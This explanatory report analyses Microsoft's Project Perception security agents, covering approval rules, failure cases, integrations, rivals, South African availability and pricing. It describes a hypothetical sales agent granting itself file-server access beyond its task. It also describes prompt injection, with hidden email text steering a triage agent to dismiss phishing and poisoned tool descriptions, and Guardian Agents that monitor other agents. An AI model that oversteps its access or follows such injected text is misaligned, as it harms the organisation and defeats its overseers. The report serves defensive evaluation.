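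## What can the agents do without human approval, and what could go wrong?

Perception's agents can read security records, judge alerts, reconstruct attacks and draft fixes without human approval. People make the final decision on what Microsoft calls "critical" or "high-impact" actions. Microsoft doesn't define either term on its product page, so buyers have to infer from scattered remarks which actions need approval.

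### From a recommendation to an approval

In an invented case, the Attack Investigation Agent concludes that a thief is using Maria's account and recommends isolating her laptop.

The agent has its own identity and permissions, as an employee does. Microsoft says its agents run with least-privilege access, meaning only the access a task needs. This agent, for example, needs to read sign-in records but not to delete accounts. Forrester recommends separate permissions for each agent, even when agents work as a team. If they all shared one powerful account, a mistake by one could do more damage, and the records might not show which agent had made it.

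Staff also have permissions, which depend on their roles. A trainee might be able to follow the investigation but not approve the isolation. According to United Nations University, which summarized the preview's documentation, users can read the agent's reasoning and then approve the recommendation, reject it or suggest an alternative. They can also stop the session.

Stopping a session keeps the agent from going further but may not undo what it has already done. The university asked what rollback mechanisms exist, and Microsoft's product page still doesn't describe any. Microsoft does say Perception logs every agent action, so staff should at least be able to see what they have to undo.

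### Which actions count as critical?

Customers seem to decide, at least in part, which actions need human approval. TechRepublic wrote in August that they would need to establish this, and Microsoft now advises them to set "clear policies and approval requirements". United Nations University wrote that high-impact actions "can require" approval, which suggests that approval is a setting, but it also asked whether customers could customize the approval policies. Daws (2026), in *Microsoft Perception coordinates security response agents*, reported that Microsoft had kept human approval for high-impact actions in the November release.

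It is also unclear whether Microsoft requires human approval for some actions or lets customers switch it off for all of them.

The table shows what Microsoft and outside analysts have said about particular actions.

| Action | Human approval | What a mistake could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triage an alert | None mentioned | Leave an attack uninvestigated |
| Investigate an attack | None mentioned, and a trigger can start it | Send the team after the wrong account |
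| Contain an account or isolate a device | The agent recommends it | Lock out an employee or stop a server |
| Apply a temporary shield | Not specified | Block legitimate traffic |
| Install a patch | Required | Break software that people depend on |
| Change an application's code | A developer accepts or rejects it | Break the application |

Containing accounts and isolating devices are the actions most likely to stop needing human approval. Montenegro reported in July that Microsoft had left autonomous remediation out of the preview. Agents were due to start taking reversible actions on their own, such as isolating a machine, later in 2026, while riskier ones, such as patching, would still need approval. In its launch report, Axios said the agents could write and deploy patches but did not mention approval.

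In November, Microsoft still described the agent as recommending device isolation. With less than four weeks of the year left, Microsoft has either postponed the first autonomous step or released it with little publicity.

### Who can change a playbook?

During the preview, Microsoft managed the playbooks. Customers could decide whether to run a playbook but couldn't edit it, for example to add a step requiring the payroll manager's approval before the agents acted on a payroll server.

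It isn't clear that this changed in November, since Microsoft's November announcement and product page don't mention editing a playbook's steps. Customers have some freedom because they can describe an objective in chat, but this is less predictable than editing the steps, since the system determines how to carry out the request.

Microsoft Sentinel, a separate product, also has playbooks, which are automated workflows that customers can write. Trent described a new tool that generates Sentinel playbooks from a request in ordinary language. The tool is not evidence that customers can edit Perception's playbooks.

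Fixed playbooks are more secure in one respect, because an intruder who takes over an administrator's account can't quietly remove a step from a playbook that only Microsoft can edit. Fixed playbooks also prevent customers from making bad changes themselves, though a hospital and a software company will probably want approvals at different points.

### Machine speed with a person in the middle

Microsoft promises on its product page that its protection "acts at machine speed", but also says that customers approve high-impact actions. The agents can read records and build a timeline without a person because these steps change nothing. The approval requirement delays them only at the end, before they lock an account or change a server.

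Montenegro's main criticism is that Perception would start to protect anyone only when its agents act autonomously, which Microsoft is holding back. Montenegro still thinks that holding it back is "the right call", and notes that Google's CodeMender also hands its code fixes to a developer before anyone installs them. On this view, getting people to trust an agent to carry out a fix is harder than proposing one.

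Weston largely agreed at the launch. He told Axios that Microsoft expects organizations to build trust gradually and that the company still has to "earn the right" to make the agents more autonomous. That is sensible, but it needs a test. Microsoft could publish how often customers reject each kind of recommendation and how often they reverse actions they approved. A low reversal rate for isolating laptops would be a reason to automate that action, but little reason to automate server patching.

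### How much does an approval delay cost?

This example is hypothetical and takes only its length from the 85-minute attack that Microsoft described. The intruder takes over one new account every five minutes, and Defender raises an alert after 10 minutes. Perception then needs 15 minutes to investigate and recommend containment. Containment stops the attack as soon as someone approves it.

| | No approval needed | 5-minute delay | 60-minute delay |
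| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent recommends containment | Minute 25 | Minute 25 | Minute 25 |
| Containment takes effect | Minute 25 | Minute 30 | Minute 85 |
| Attack time prevented | 60 minutes | 55 minutes | None |
| Accounts taken over | 5 | 6 | 17 |

Waiting five minutes for approval means losing one more account, which many organizations would accept in return for a human check. Waiting 60 minutes means losing 12 more and makes the agent's quick investigation useless. In this example, having somebody on duty to approve actions quickly therefore gives most of the benefit of full autonomy.

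The result depends heavily on the investigation taking 15 minutes. If it took an hour instead, the agent would make its recommendation at minute 70, and even with a five-minute approval, the intruder would have 15 accounts by then. Because a fast approval can't make up for a late alert, a buyer should time the whole process, from the start of a simulated attack to the moment the account stops working.

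Removing the approval step creates its own risk, because the agents could act on false alarms. In the triage example from the previous section, the agent flagged about 47 alerts, of which fewer than eight were real. If the system had locked an account for every flagged alert, it would have locked out about 40 innocent people. The investigation that follows triage should clear many of these people, but Microsoft hasn't published how many.

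Approval can become a formality. If each of the same 47 alerts led to a request and an analyst spent five minutes on each request, reviewing them all would take almost four hours. An analyst with other work to do will be tempted to click "approve" after ten seconds, and the log will record that click as human oversight. A realistic test of the approval process should therefore include several requests arriving at once.

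An organization could reduce both problems by approving some actions in advance. It might let agents contain ordinary staff accounts at night but require human approval for administrators' accounts and anything connected to payroll. This would work only if Perception lets customers customize its approval policies in that much detail. Trent calls approval gates "the new runbook", meaning the written procedure a SOC follows. That seems right, though someone still has to write the rules before an attack.

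### A wrong fix that causes an outage

In the earlier example, a green agent found that it could protect the payroll database at Maria's company by deleting an administrator password saved on the file server. Suppose the company's nightly reports also depend on that password. An analyst could read the agent's explanation, agree with all of it and approve the deletion, and the reports would still fail that night.

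Approval is the main safeguard against this kind of failure, but it didn't help here. The analyst checked the agent's reasoning, which was sound, but the agent had no information about the reports and the analyst didn't know about them either. Someone who runs the reporting server would have been a better approver. United Nations University asked whether organizations can enforce separation of duties, dividing a sensitive task between people so that nobody controls all of it. For a fix like this one, the security team could approve the goal and the server's owner could approve the change.

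Forrester advises customers to keep agents from taking irreversible actions. This is good advice, but reversible actions can also do harm. If an agent isolates a payroll server, an administrator can reconnect it in a minute, but the company may already have missed payday. Other actions, such as deleting a password, are reversible only if somebody has kept a copy.

Before approving a fix, customers can lower the risk by trying it on a few machines and writing down how to undo it. The IT department's control over patch installation should help, but Microsoft doesn't describe an equivalent for the other kinds of fix.

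### A real attack that the agent dismisses

Dismissing an alert changes no account, device or setting, so it probably doesn't count as a high-impact action, and the approval step may never apply to it. As a safeguard, Microsoft has the Triage Agent explain its verdict and Perception log the work, so an analyst can review the decision. But analysts use a triage agent because they don't have time to read every alert, and they have the least reason to open the ones it labels harmless.

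Trent describes how such a mistake can stay hidden. Security searches look for values in particular columns of a table, and some organizations don't collect the data for every column. A search of an empty column returns no matches, just as it would if there had been no attack. More than half of the 22 detection rules that Trent shared in August depended on data that some organizations wouldn't have. Trent warns that a chain of agents built on an empty column fails just as silently as a rule that a person wrote, "only faster and at scale".

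This failure might not be visible in the log, which could show that the agent ran the right search, found no matches and reached a reasonable verdict. Forrester adds that an agent without the right data may make some up, and its explanation could then look more complete than the evidence behind it. An analyst reviewing a dismissal should open at least one of the original records and check that the data the agent searched exists.

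The planted attacks described in the previous section would reveal many of these failures, including ones caused by missing data. Organizations would have to repeat the attacks, because a change to a data source can break a search that used to work.

### Hostile text in the data agents read

An AI model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, so it may follow an instruction that an attacker has hidden in an email or a web page. This attack, called prompt injection, is a particular problem for a security agent because its job includes reading things that attackers wrote.

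Microsoft says in its Defender documentation that local AI agents, meaning coding assistants and similar programs on people's computers, "can't reliably separate trusted content from hidden instructions". That statement isn't about Perception, but Perception's agents also run on language models, and since November the Threat Intelligence Agent has been able to read articles from outside Microsoft.

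An agent's tools can also carry hostile text. TechRepublic reported that Microsoft had warned about poisoned descriptions of MCP tools. An attacker who alters a description can steer an authorized agent into disclosing data or taking an unintended action. The tool calls would look legitimate because the agent has permission to make them.

For local agents, Defender checks text at three points:

1. when the user enters a prompt
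2. before the agent uses a tool
3. after the tool returns its result

One protection Microsoft describes can record a suspicious instruction or block it before the agent acts, but the description doesn't say that it covers Perception's agents. Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions it needs, and human approval also limit the damage such an instruction can do. For example, an agent without permission to delete accounts can't delete one, however persuasive the instruction.

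These protections work better against harmful actions than against attacks that make an agent do nothing. If hidden text in a phishing email leads the Triage Agent to classify it as harmless, the agent needs no extra permission and takes no dangerous action that a person could reject. Checks on incoming text might still catch the hidden instruction. Customers could test for this weakness by including emails with hidden instructions among their planted attacks and comparing the agent's verdicts on the same emails with and without the instructions.

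### Misuse of an agent's own access

An intruder may not need to fool an agent if they can take control of it. If the agent can investigate everything, the intruder can use it to find what to steal. Montenegro warns that autonomous agents concentrate trust and "blast radius", the amount of damage one compromise can do.

Suppose an intruder steals the login of a security analyst at Maria's company. They might be able to ask Perception in chat for a route to the payroll database and get an answer based on the company's own network map. Without Perception, they would have to search the network machine by machine, and each mistake could set off an alert.

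The log would record the question, but the question would look like an analyst's ordinary work. Buyers should therefore protect access to Perception as carefully as they protect administrator accounts.

Montenegro reports that Perception uses Microsoft Entra Agent ID to help govern its agents. Microsoft built this identity service because ordinary user and application accounts don't suit software that makes its own decisions. It lets administrators limit what an agent can reach and monitor what it does. Agents can share a blueprint, a template that sets their permissions and policies. According to Microsoft's introduction to the service, if something goes wrong, disabling the blueprint shuts down every agent made from it. It is unclear whether customers can do this with Perception's agents.

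An emergency shutdown is useful, but during an attack it could also stop the agents the SOC relies on for defense. In a November article about AI agents in general, Montenegro argued that a kill switch acts late, stops the whole agent and depends on monitoring that the agent may be able to interfere with. Limiting an agent's authority beforehand works even if nobody notices the attack.

Neither measure helps much if the intruder steals the account of a person who approves actions. The intruder could then request a harmful change and approve it, and the log would record it as properly authorized. Requiring a second person to approve the most dangerous changes would make this harder, but would add another delay.

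### Agentic insiders and Guardian Agents

On 19 October, Microsoft extended Project Perception to cover the AI agents that companies use for other work. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) presents new ways for Perception and Microsoft 365 E7, a business subscription, to contain these agents. An insider threat is usually an employee who misuses legitimate access, and an "agentic insider" is an AI agent that does harm with access the company gave it, even if no criminal has taken it over.

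According to *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026), Microsoft reasons that an agent may reach its goal in a way no sensible employee would, because companies train advanced models to achieve outcomes, not to exercise an organization's judgment. Microsoft concludes that a company shouldn't trust an agent just because the company installed it.

The system is meant to work in four steps:

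1. It uses records from accounts, devices, networks and other sources to find the agents a company is running.
2. The company brings those agents under management by giving them identities, permissions and policies.
3. The system calculates the risk of what each agent is trying to do at that moment.
4. Guardian Agents, working with Perception's blue and green agents, supervise the agent and intervene as the risk rises.

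Suppose a sales agent at Maria's company has to attach a price list to an email but can't open the folder, so it tries to give itself access to the whole file server. Each step serves the agent's task, but together they are alarming. *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the new features can block an agent from making changes, require a person to step in, or shut the agent down.

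An agent blocked from making changes may still be able to do some of its work. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) explains that an agent could lose permission to change data partway through a task but keep permission to read it. The sales agent could still look up a price, but it couldn't alter anyone's access to the file server. This limits accidental damage well but does less to prevent leaks, since an agent that can still read salaries may be able to repeat them elsewhere.

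Continuous scoring also depends on knowing reliably what is normal. An accounting agent may suddenly read thousands of invoices because something has gone wrong or because it's the end of the financial year. If the score rises too easily, the Guardian Agents will interrupt useful work. Microsoft says better supervision will require more insight into why an agent acts, including the model's internal reasoning, so the hardest part of the problem remains unsolved.

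### Who guards Perception's agents?

*Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covers the same tools. If the quotation in its title is accurate, it also applies to Perception, because Microsoft lists frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, among the models Perception uses. The agents also have access to sensitive records, which makes them the kind of insider Microsoft is warning about.

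The October accounts don't say that Guardian Agents supervise Perception's own agents. In Lagonsin's summary, the blue and green agents are among the supervisors. The Dynamic Agent Risk scores cover Microsoft's agents as well as other companies', so they may include these agents. But a risk score is only a warning, and a person or system still has to act on it.

Even if Guardian Agents do monitor Perception, they may make similar mistakes if they run on a similar model. Hidden text that fools a green agent could also fool its Guardian Agent, especially if both read the same email. Fixed permission limits don't have this weakness, because they don't depend on a model's judgment.

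A buyer can answer part of this question in a trial by checking whether Perception's agents appear in the Dynamic Agent Risk list and asking Microsoft to demonstrate a Guardian Agent blocking a green agent mid-task.

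## Which other companies' products connect to it, and what do rivals offer?

Perception reportedly launched with five partner integrations, but Microsoft names none in its launch post or on the preview's product page. The eight data sources in the post's diagram are all Microsoft's own, and Microsoft says the agents act through "Microsoft Security products". The integrations that United Nations University listed in August (Defender, Entra ID, Sentinel and Azure Resource Manager) also belong to Microsoft.

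In the launch demonstration, Perception sent a proposed fix to GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Perception's MCP server is more open, since it lets other AI programs send requests to the agents. Data from other companies' products can also reach Perception indirectly through Sentinel, which collects their logs. It is unclear how much of that outside data the agents used during the preview.

| Product | What it connects to | What passes between them | Status |
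| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub | Perception | Proposed code fixes go to GitHub | Shown in July |
| Other AI programs | Perception's MCP server | Requests go in, findings come back | In use at Insight Enterprises during the preview |
| XBOW | Sentinel and Security Copilot | Findings from security tests go to Microsoft's tools | Announced in March, before Perception |
| Products from specific outside vendors | Three of Perception's blue agents | Alerts and records go to the agents | Announced in November, apparently in preview |

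### Partners of Sentinel and Security Copilot

XBOW sells AI software for penetration testing. RCP's *XBOW Expands Penetration Testing Capabilities Across Microsoft Security Ecosystem* (2026) reports that XBOW designed its expanded service to work with Sentinel and Security Copilot and to show possible attack paths in Microsoft-based systems. XBOW (2026) said customers would get the connection through Microsoft's online stores and Security Copilot's agent gallery. The backup companies Rubrik and Commvault have also connected products to Sentinel and Security Copilot.

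Perception and Security Copilot are separate products, so XBOW's listing in the Copilot gallery is not evidence that a Perception playbook can start an XBOW test.

The Sentinel connections matter more because they can give the agents access to outside data. Microsoft was working on this before Perception existed. It promised customers that outside data would reach Sentinel reliably, without complex custom code. Adams (2026), in *Extending App Assure's Sentinel Promise through the Sentinel Advisory Service*, then announced help for software companies that build Sentinel connectors. In a later post, Microsoft said these connectors give people and AI agents in Defender a fuller view of the environment.

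By November, Microsoft was previewing its own Web App Pen Test Agent, which does a similar job to XBOW inside Perception. In July, Montenegro had expected Microsoft to absorb tools that do a single job and work entirely within Microsoft's products, while specialists would survive where customers want depth and proof. A customer who already pays for XBOW could run both agents on the same application and compare the weaknesses each one proves.

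### What changed in November?

In the November release, Microsoft extended the Triage, Attack Investigation and Detection Authoring agents to data from "specific third-party vendors", and said more vendors would follow in the coming months. Kovacs lists integrations among the parts still in preview. Buyers should check whether the current vendor list covers each of their important products and which of the three agents can use its data.

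Suppose Maria's company uses Microsoft for email and sign-ins, but protects its laptops with a second company's software and its network with a third company's firewall. If Perception supports both outside products, its agents could do three new things:

- The Triage Agent could judge an alert from the laptop software.
- The Attack Investigation Agent could follow the thief from the Microsoft sign-in to Maria's laptop, and from there to a connection that the firewall recorded.
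- The Detection Authoring Agent could write a rule that looks for an odd sign-in followed by unusual firewall traffic.

This would eliminate much of the copying between search screens that slows manual investigations. A SOC that has to search more products could gain more from it.

The records still have to match. If one product calls the laptop "LT-0417" and another calls it "Maria-PC", the agent may miss the connection.

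The agents probably also can't use outside data until it is in Microsoft's systems. Microsoft refers to third-party "tables, and schemas", and the Detection Authoring Agent writes its rules in KQL, Microsoft's query language. A company that keeps its logs in a rival's system may therefore have to store some of those logs twice.

All three agents are blue. Microsoft doesn't say the change applies to the Recon Agent or the Posture Prioritization Agent. Maria's company might get a good investigation of an attack through its firewall but never see the firewall's weak settings in its list of things to fix. Montenegro argued in July that results would depend more on how well the agents cover other clouds, non-Microsoft products and unmanaged machines than on the quality of the models. The November change improves that coverage for investigations, but apparently not for prevention.

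### Can the agents act in another company's product?

This change probably doesn't yet let the three agents act on other companies' products. Microsoft announced it under a heading about what agents can "see and act on", but the new abilities it describes for these agents all involve reading data. On its current product page, Microsoft says that Perception's sensors are part of its own security products, and gives no example of an actuator that changes another company's product.

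This is because Defender can isolate a laptop that it already runs on, but Maria's laptop runs a competitor's software. To send commands to that software, Microsoft would need a separate connection, the competitor's cooperation and the customer's permission.

Without that connection, an analyst has to read Perception's recommendation, open the other product and isolate the laptop there. If finding the laptop took ten minutes, an attacker moving at the pace of the hypothetical 85-minute attack would compromise two more accounts in that time.

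Because Microsoft runs the company's sign-ins, someone can still approve containing Maria's account in Microsoft's system. This stops the thief from signing in with it, though the laptop stays connected. A company that also gets its sign-in service from another supplier would lose this option. It might be able to use a Sentinel playbook to send commands to other products instead, but its staff would have to build and maintain the connection.

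TechRepublic advised companies that use security products from several vendors to confirm which data and which actions Perception supports outside Microsoft's ecosystem. The two need separate checks because Perception may accept data from a vendor's product without being able to isolate a machine through it.

### Firms that sell or run Perception for customers

Microsoft also uses "partners" for consultants, resellers and companies that run security operations for others. They may help a customer set up Perception or watch its alerts, but hiring one doesn't connect another product to the agents. For example, Microsoft's *MDASH Engaged Partners* features executives from Accenture and PwC. One endorsement there bases its praise of MDASH on "early discussions and exposure" rather than on results.

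WWT's *Microsoft's Project Perception makes a statement on Agentic AI defense* argues that the advantage comes from the system a company builds around several models, including its data and guardrails, rather than from any one model. This view is sensible, though WWT is a technology services firm with a commercial interest in helping to build such systems.

Unlike Perception, a service firm can provide a person on duty at 3 a.m. to approve containing an account. For a small company, this could be worth more than any of the agents. The contract would have to specify which actions the firm may approve and how quickly it must respond.

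Microsoft wants these firms to do more than watch alerts. Aarti Borkar, who runs customer success for Microsoft's security business, said at a partner event that partners can resolve 60% to 70% of security incidents automatically and so grow without hiring, CRN reported. The claim came from a sales presentation, and CRN didn't say how Microsoft counted a resolved incident. Microsoft is also designing an agentic security specialization, a credential for firms that use AI to detect and respond to attacks.

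CRN reports that Microsoft has introduced a bonus for partners who replace products from certain competitors, and that it now pays up to 80% more for each project involving Sentinel. If a consultant recommends replacing a rival's laptop protection with Defender, the customer should ask whether the consultant will receive a bonus for it, even though the recommendation may well be right.

### Google's AI Threat Defense and Wiz

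Google released AI Threat Defense in May, about two months before Microsoft announced Perception. It uses red, blue and green agents from Wiz, a cloud security company. Infosecurity Magazine called Perception "akin to" Google's product, and Techzine described the two as essentially the same concept, in which three types of agents work from a security graph. Techzine said Google's parent company valued Wiz at more than $30 billion because of that graph.

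Wiz and Microsoft have different data mainly because they started with different products. Wiz became known for mapping what customers run in the cloud, including on services that compete with Google's. Microsoft has especially good data on sign-ins, email, Windows computers and its own cloud. A company that runs its products on several clouds may find Wiz's map more complete, while an insurance company with 5,000 office staff on Windows may do better with Microsoft's.

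Microsoft certainly has a larger presence in security than its rivals. Gallot said at the launch that Microsoft sees about 100 trillion signals a day, and Techzine wrote that no other vendor has as much security data and software in use. Montenegro cites a July survey of 953 respondents in which about three-quarters of the security respondents used Microsoft for information security. Data from so many customers helps Microsoft recognize a new attack early. But Microsoft can't tell from other companies' data what happened on Maria's firewall, and many of the Microsoft customers in that survey presumably use other security products too.

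On actions, Forrester saw Microsoft's coordination as the main difference. Wiz gives users ways to coordinate its agents, while Perception does more of the coordinating itself, from finding a weakness to fixing it. Forrester made this comparison on the day of Microsoft's launch, from a demonstration, and the agent that coordinates fixes was still in preview in November. Microsoft's customers couldn't edit Perception's playbooks during the preview, so a team with its own way of working might prefer to arrange the agents itself.

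Both companies leave the final decision on code changes to a developer. For other kinds of action, a buyer can compare the two by asking each to demonstrate the same task, such as blocking public access to a file store, and counting the approvals required.

Google launched a cyber model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, the week before Microsoft announced its own, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's introduces its first agent-powered cybersecurity model* (2026). Google also makes its own large general models, while Microsoft's MDASH still depends on one from OpenAI.

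### Other security platforms and models

Montenegro lists Amazon Web Services, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne among the companies releasing some form of agentic security, and thinks customers will soon expect it from every large platform. In Montenegro's view, Microsoft's real advantage is how deeply its sign-in systems, Windows computers and management tools are already embedded in large organizations.

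The same argument can favor a competitor. If CrowdStrike's software already protects a company's laptops, it can monitor and isolate them, so CrowdStrike's agents can act where Microsoft's may only be able to read data. A company with mostly non-Microsoft tools should therefore try its main supplier's agents before adding Perception.

Some of the rivals that reporters compare with Microsoft sell models instead of complete systems. The table shows how four products differ.

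| Product | Data it uses | What it does | What people decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Perception | A map built mostly from Microsoft products | Finds weaknesses, investigates attacks and coordinates some fixes | Whether to take high-impact actions |
| Google AI Threat Defense | Wiz's security graph | Uses red, blue and green agents | How to coordinate the agents, at least in part |
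| Anthropic's Mythos | Whatever the customer's software gives it | Finds vulnerabilities | Depends on the software around it |
| Cisco's Antares | Source code | Locates vulnerabilities | What to do about them |

Mythos and Antares compete with MDASH more than with Perception. A SOC that bought access to Mythos would still have to connect it to sign-in records, give it tools and decide what it may do. That is a lot of work, but the SOC would control the permissions and could later replace the model.

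Antares's models are open-weight, so customers can download them and run them on their own computers. This suits an organization that doesn't want to send its code to an outside company. But these small models locate flaws in code, which is only a fraction of what Perception does.

### One supplier or several?

The case for buying everything from Microsoft is mostly practical. The agents can act without a connector that could break when another company updates its product. Staff manage one set of permissions, and if a fix fails, they can call one company, which can't blame another supplier.

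The first argument against relying on a single vendor is that one failure can disable several systems at once. An organization may already use Microsoft for Windows, sign-ins, email and attack detection, and Perception adds investigation and part of the repair. An outage in Microsoft's sign-in service could then lock out employees and also keep analysts from opening Defender to find out why.

Adding a second supplier's product helps if it misses different attacks than Microsoft's does. Suppose Microsoft's detection misses 10% of attacks and the other company's misses 20%. If the misses are independent, 2% of attacks get past both (0.10 × 0.20). But if both products rely on the same incomplete sign-in log, they will tend to miss the same attacks, and as many as 10% could get past both.

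Perception's new access to outside data could make a second supplier more useful, because analysts wouldn't have to work through two queues. It also means that the Triage Agent screens both suppliers' alerts. If the agent recognizes 95% of the attacks that the products detect, the company catches about 86% of all attacks with Microsoft's product alone, which detects 90% (0.90 × 0.95), and about 93% with two independent products, which together detect 98% (0.98 × 0.95). Adding more products could not raise the total above 95%, because the Triage Agent would still dismiss one detected attack in 20. Analysts should therefore check some of the second supplier's most serious alerts themselves.

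Perception's use of several models protects customers if one model falls behind, but Microsoft still chooses the models and controls the harness, the playbooks and the map. Montenegro points out that Microsoft itself depends on OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both its suppliers and its rivals. In the week of the launch, Microsoft joined an NVIDIA-led alliance that supports open-weight models, which Montenegro sees as a way to weaken the two labs' pricing power.

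Leaving would get harder the more a customer used the product. A customer that left could probably take its logs, but it would have to translate hundreds of KQL rules for another product and replace the playbooks. It would also lose the benefit of its staff's experience with which agent verdicts to trust. Keeping a plain-language description of each rule and a separate copy of the most important logs would make a later move much easier.

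For an organization that already uses Microsoft for most of its security, the convenience probably outweighs these risks, especially if it keeps an independent product on a few critical systems such as payroll and backups. The balance is different for a company with mostly non-Microsoft tools, because it would come to depend on Microsoft for agents that can read some of its data but may not be able to act on what they find.

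## Who could use the preview, including in South Africa, and what does it cost?

Microsoft seems to have admitted only some customers to the preview, and South African organizations got access on the same day as organizations elsewhere. Microsoft's product page explains how customers pay but gives no rate.

### Was the preview public or private?

Software companies usually call a preview public when any customer can switch it on, and private when the company chooses the participants. Microsoft announced a public preview for 3 August and later called it a "limited public preview", which fits neither meaning well.

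| Source | Description of the preview | Who could join |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's launch text | Public | Customers around the world |
| CRN | Private | Not specified |
| Forrester | Private | A select group of customers |
| Foley | Worldwide | Business customers already testing MDASH |
| TechRepublic | Public | No detailed eligibility rules available |

"Private" probably wasn't one reporter's slip. CRN interviewed several Microsoft security executives at the launch event, and Forrester used the same word that day.

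Foley's version reconciles most of the others. If Microsoft admitted only companies that were already testing MDASH, it could announce the preview publicly and offer it in every country while still turning most customers away. But Foley wrote a week before the preview opened, and no other account in the table includes this condition. Microsoft may also have relaxed it later. Nanfor sold a training course on Perception during the preview, which would have made little business sense if only a handful of companies could use the product.

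The clearest requirement was Microsoft Defender, since the agents initially worked only there. Customers seem to have paid during the preview, because Microsoft's product page described pay-as-you-go charges at the time. Neither that version of the page nor the current one lists the Defender licenses a customer needs, so it makes sense for a buyer to get that list before budgeting for anything else.

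Who got in also affects how much other buyers can learn from the preview. Companies that volunteer to test a new system of security agents tend to have capable security teams. A successful investigation at a company as large as TÜV SÜD is weak evidence of how the agents would perform at a 40-person firm whose only IT specialist also handles everyday tech support.

### What was different in South Africa?

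The preview released in South Africa was the worldwide one. Tredger, writing for the Johannesburg news site ITWeb, reported that Microsoft would release the public preview in South Africa in August. Gadget's *Project Perception links cyber agents* (2026) confirmed two weeks after the opening date that the preview had begun. Another South African outlet, IT-Online, ran Microsoft's international launch text, including its promise to bring the system to "customers around the world".

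Tredger names no South African customer and mentions no local data storage, support team or price in rand. The local parts of the story are a Microsoft spokesperson for Africa and some statistics.

If Microsoft required companies in Perception's preview to be testing MDASH, South African companies could have met that requirement. In *Microsoft Brings MDASH Multi-Agent AI Security System to South African Customers*, Whitehead (2026) reported in June that Microsoft was offering them MDASH, almost six weeks before Perception's preview opened. It's unclear how many companies took up the offer.

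Perception's agents read sign-in records and emails, which contain personal information, and South Africa's data protection law sets conditions for sending such information abroad. A bank in Johannesburg would need to ask Microsoft where it keeps the session records and where the AI models run, because these could be in different countries.

### Is a small African company now worth attacking?

Kerissa Varma, Microsoft's chief security advisor for Africa, told the South African press that attackers used to concentrate on larger economies and valuable targets, but "AI is changing the economics of cyber crime". Varma argues that as attacks get cheaper and reach more organizations at once, businesses that attackers used to overlook become worth attacking, so they need protection around the clock.

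Suppose an attack on a small accounting firm in Durban has a 2% chance of bringing in $20,000, or $400 on average. If the attack takes $1,000 worth of work, a criminal would lose $600 on average and leave the firm alone. If AI cuts that cost to $100, the criminal would make $300 on average and have reason to try. Cheaper attacks therefore put the accounting firm at risk without making a large bank any safer, since the bank was already worth attacking at the higher cost.

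The logic is sound, though it applies equally to a small firm in Ohio. It might be more pressing in Africa because, as Tredger notes, many organizations there have had limited security resources and less mature controls. In the example, weak controls would raise the 2%.

The argument is weaker if criminals are short of time as well as money. Someone may still have to negotiate each ransom and move the payment. A gang that can handle only ten victims a week will pick the ten richest, so a small firm may stay safe even though attacking it would be profitable. AI could also take over some of that work.

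Varma's published remarks contain no figures on attacks against small African firms. The closest figure in Tredger's article is a count of attacks on South African organizations in general.

### 2,065 attacks a week

Check Point found that South African organizations faced an average of 2,065 attacks a week in June 2026, according to Tredger. The figure appears to be per organization, which would mean about 12 attacks an hour.

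Most of these can't be break-ins. If each took an analyst half an hour to investigate, every organization would need about 26 full-time analysts for this alone. Security software presumably blocks the great majority automatically, and many may be routine malicious emails or scans.

Tredger doesn't report what Check Point counted as an attack or how many organizations it observed. A security company usually counts what its own products detect, so small firms that don't buy them would be missing from its count. A few heavily attacked organizations could also raise the average.

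South Africa had fewer attacks than Angola, Nigeria and Kenya. This supports Varma a little, because Angola and Kenya have much smaller economies, so attackers evidently don't just go where the most money is. But one month of figures can't show a change, and a national average doesn't separate small firms from large ones. Several years of figures for firms with fewer than 100 employees would be a much better test.

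### How short of staff are South African organizations?

Microsoft also cited a 2024 national survey by the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a South African public research body. The survey found that 63% of cybersecurity roles in the country were partially or fully unfilled.

The share of jobs standing empty could be lower than 63%, because a role could count as "partially" unfilled even if most of its positions are filled. Suppose one company wants ten analysts and has nine, while another wants ten and has none. Both could report the role of analyst as partially or fully unfilled, although together they have filled nine of their 20 jobs. Tredger's summary doesn't include the split between partial and full vacancies or how the CSIR chose its respondents.

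The figure is also two years old, but it's still reasonable evidence of a serious shortage, which Microsoft says is hardest to manage outside business hours.

### How customers pay

During the preview, Microsoft charged for Perception in Security Compute Units (SCUs), which its Security Copilot documentation defines as units of computing capacity. Agents use more SCUs for harder tasks, so investigating a break-in should cost more than triaging one suspicious email. Customers can't work out from the definition how many SCUs a typical investigation uses.

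Since November, Microsoft has offered two ways to pay:

- **Pay-as-you-go.** The customer pays for whatever the agents use.
- **AI Flex Plan.** The customer commits to spending on Microsoft's AI services for one or three years, and pays monthly or up front. The same commitment also covers products such as GitHub Copilot and Security Copilot.

Either kind of spending counts toward an existing Azure commitment, which is a promise to spend a certain amount on Microsoft's cloud. This helps a company that would otherwise struggle to spend the promised amount, but it isn't a discount.

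The Flex Plan's shared pot is convenient if Perception needs less than expected, because developers can use the rest. But if they use it all by the end of September, the security team will have to find more money for the last three months of the year. A company that has never used Perception can't know how much to commit, so it would be safer to start with pay-as-you-go.

The current page no longer mentions SCUs. Microsoft may have changed the unit or left it out of the marketing copy. The page points to a cost estimator, but only people with administrator access can open it, so a small company comparing suppliers may have to ask a salesperson for a price.

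Customers can set a budget and track their spending by agent, playbook and user in the Defender portal. Microsoft doesn't explain on the page whether the agents stop when the budget runs out. If they do, an attack late in the month could go uninvestigated; otherwise, the budget wouldn't limit spending.

### What Security Copilot's prices can tell a buyer

Microsoft does publish rates for Security Copilot. A reserved SCU costs $4 an hour, and SCUs beyond the reserved amount cost $6 each. In Microsoft's example, a customer who has reserved four SCUs uses 7.2 in one hour and pays $16 for the reserved units plus $19.20 for the other 3.2, or $35.20 in total.

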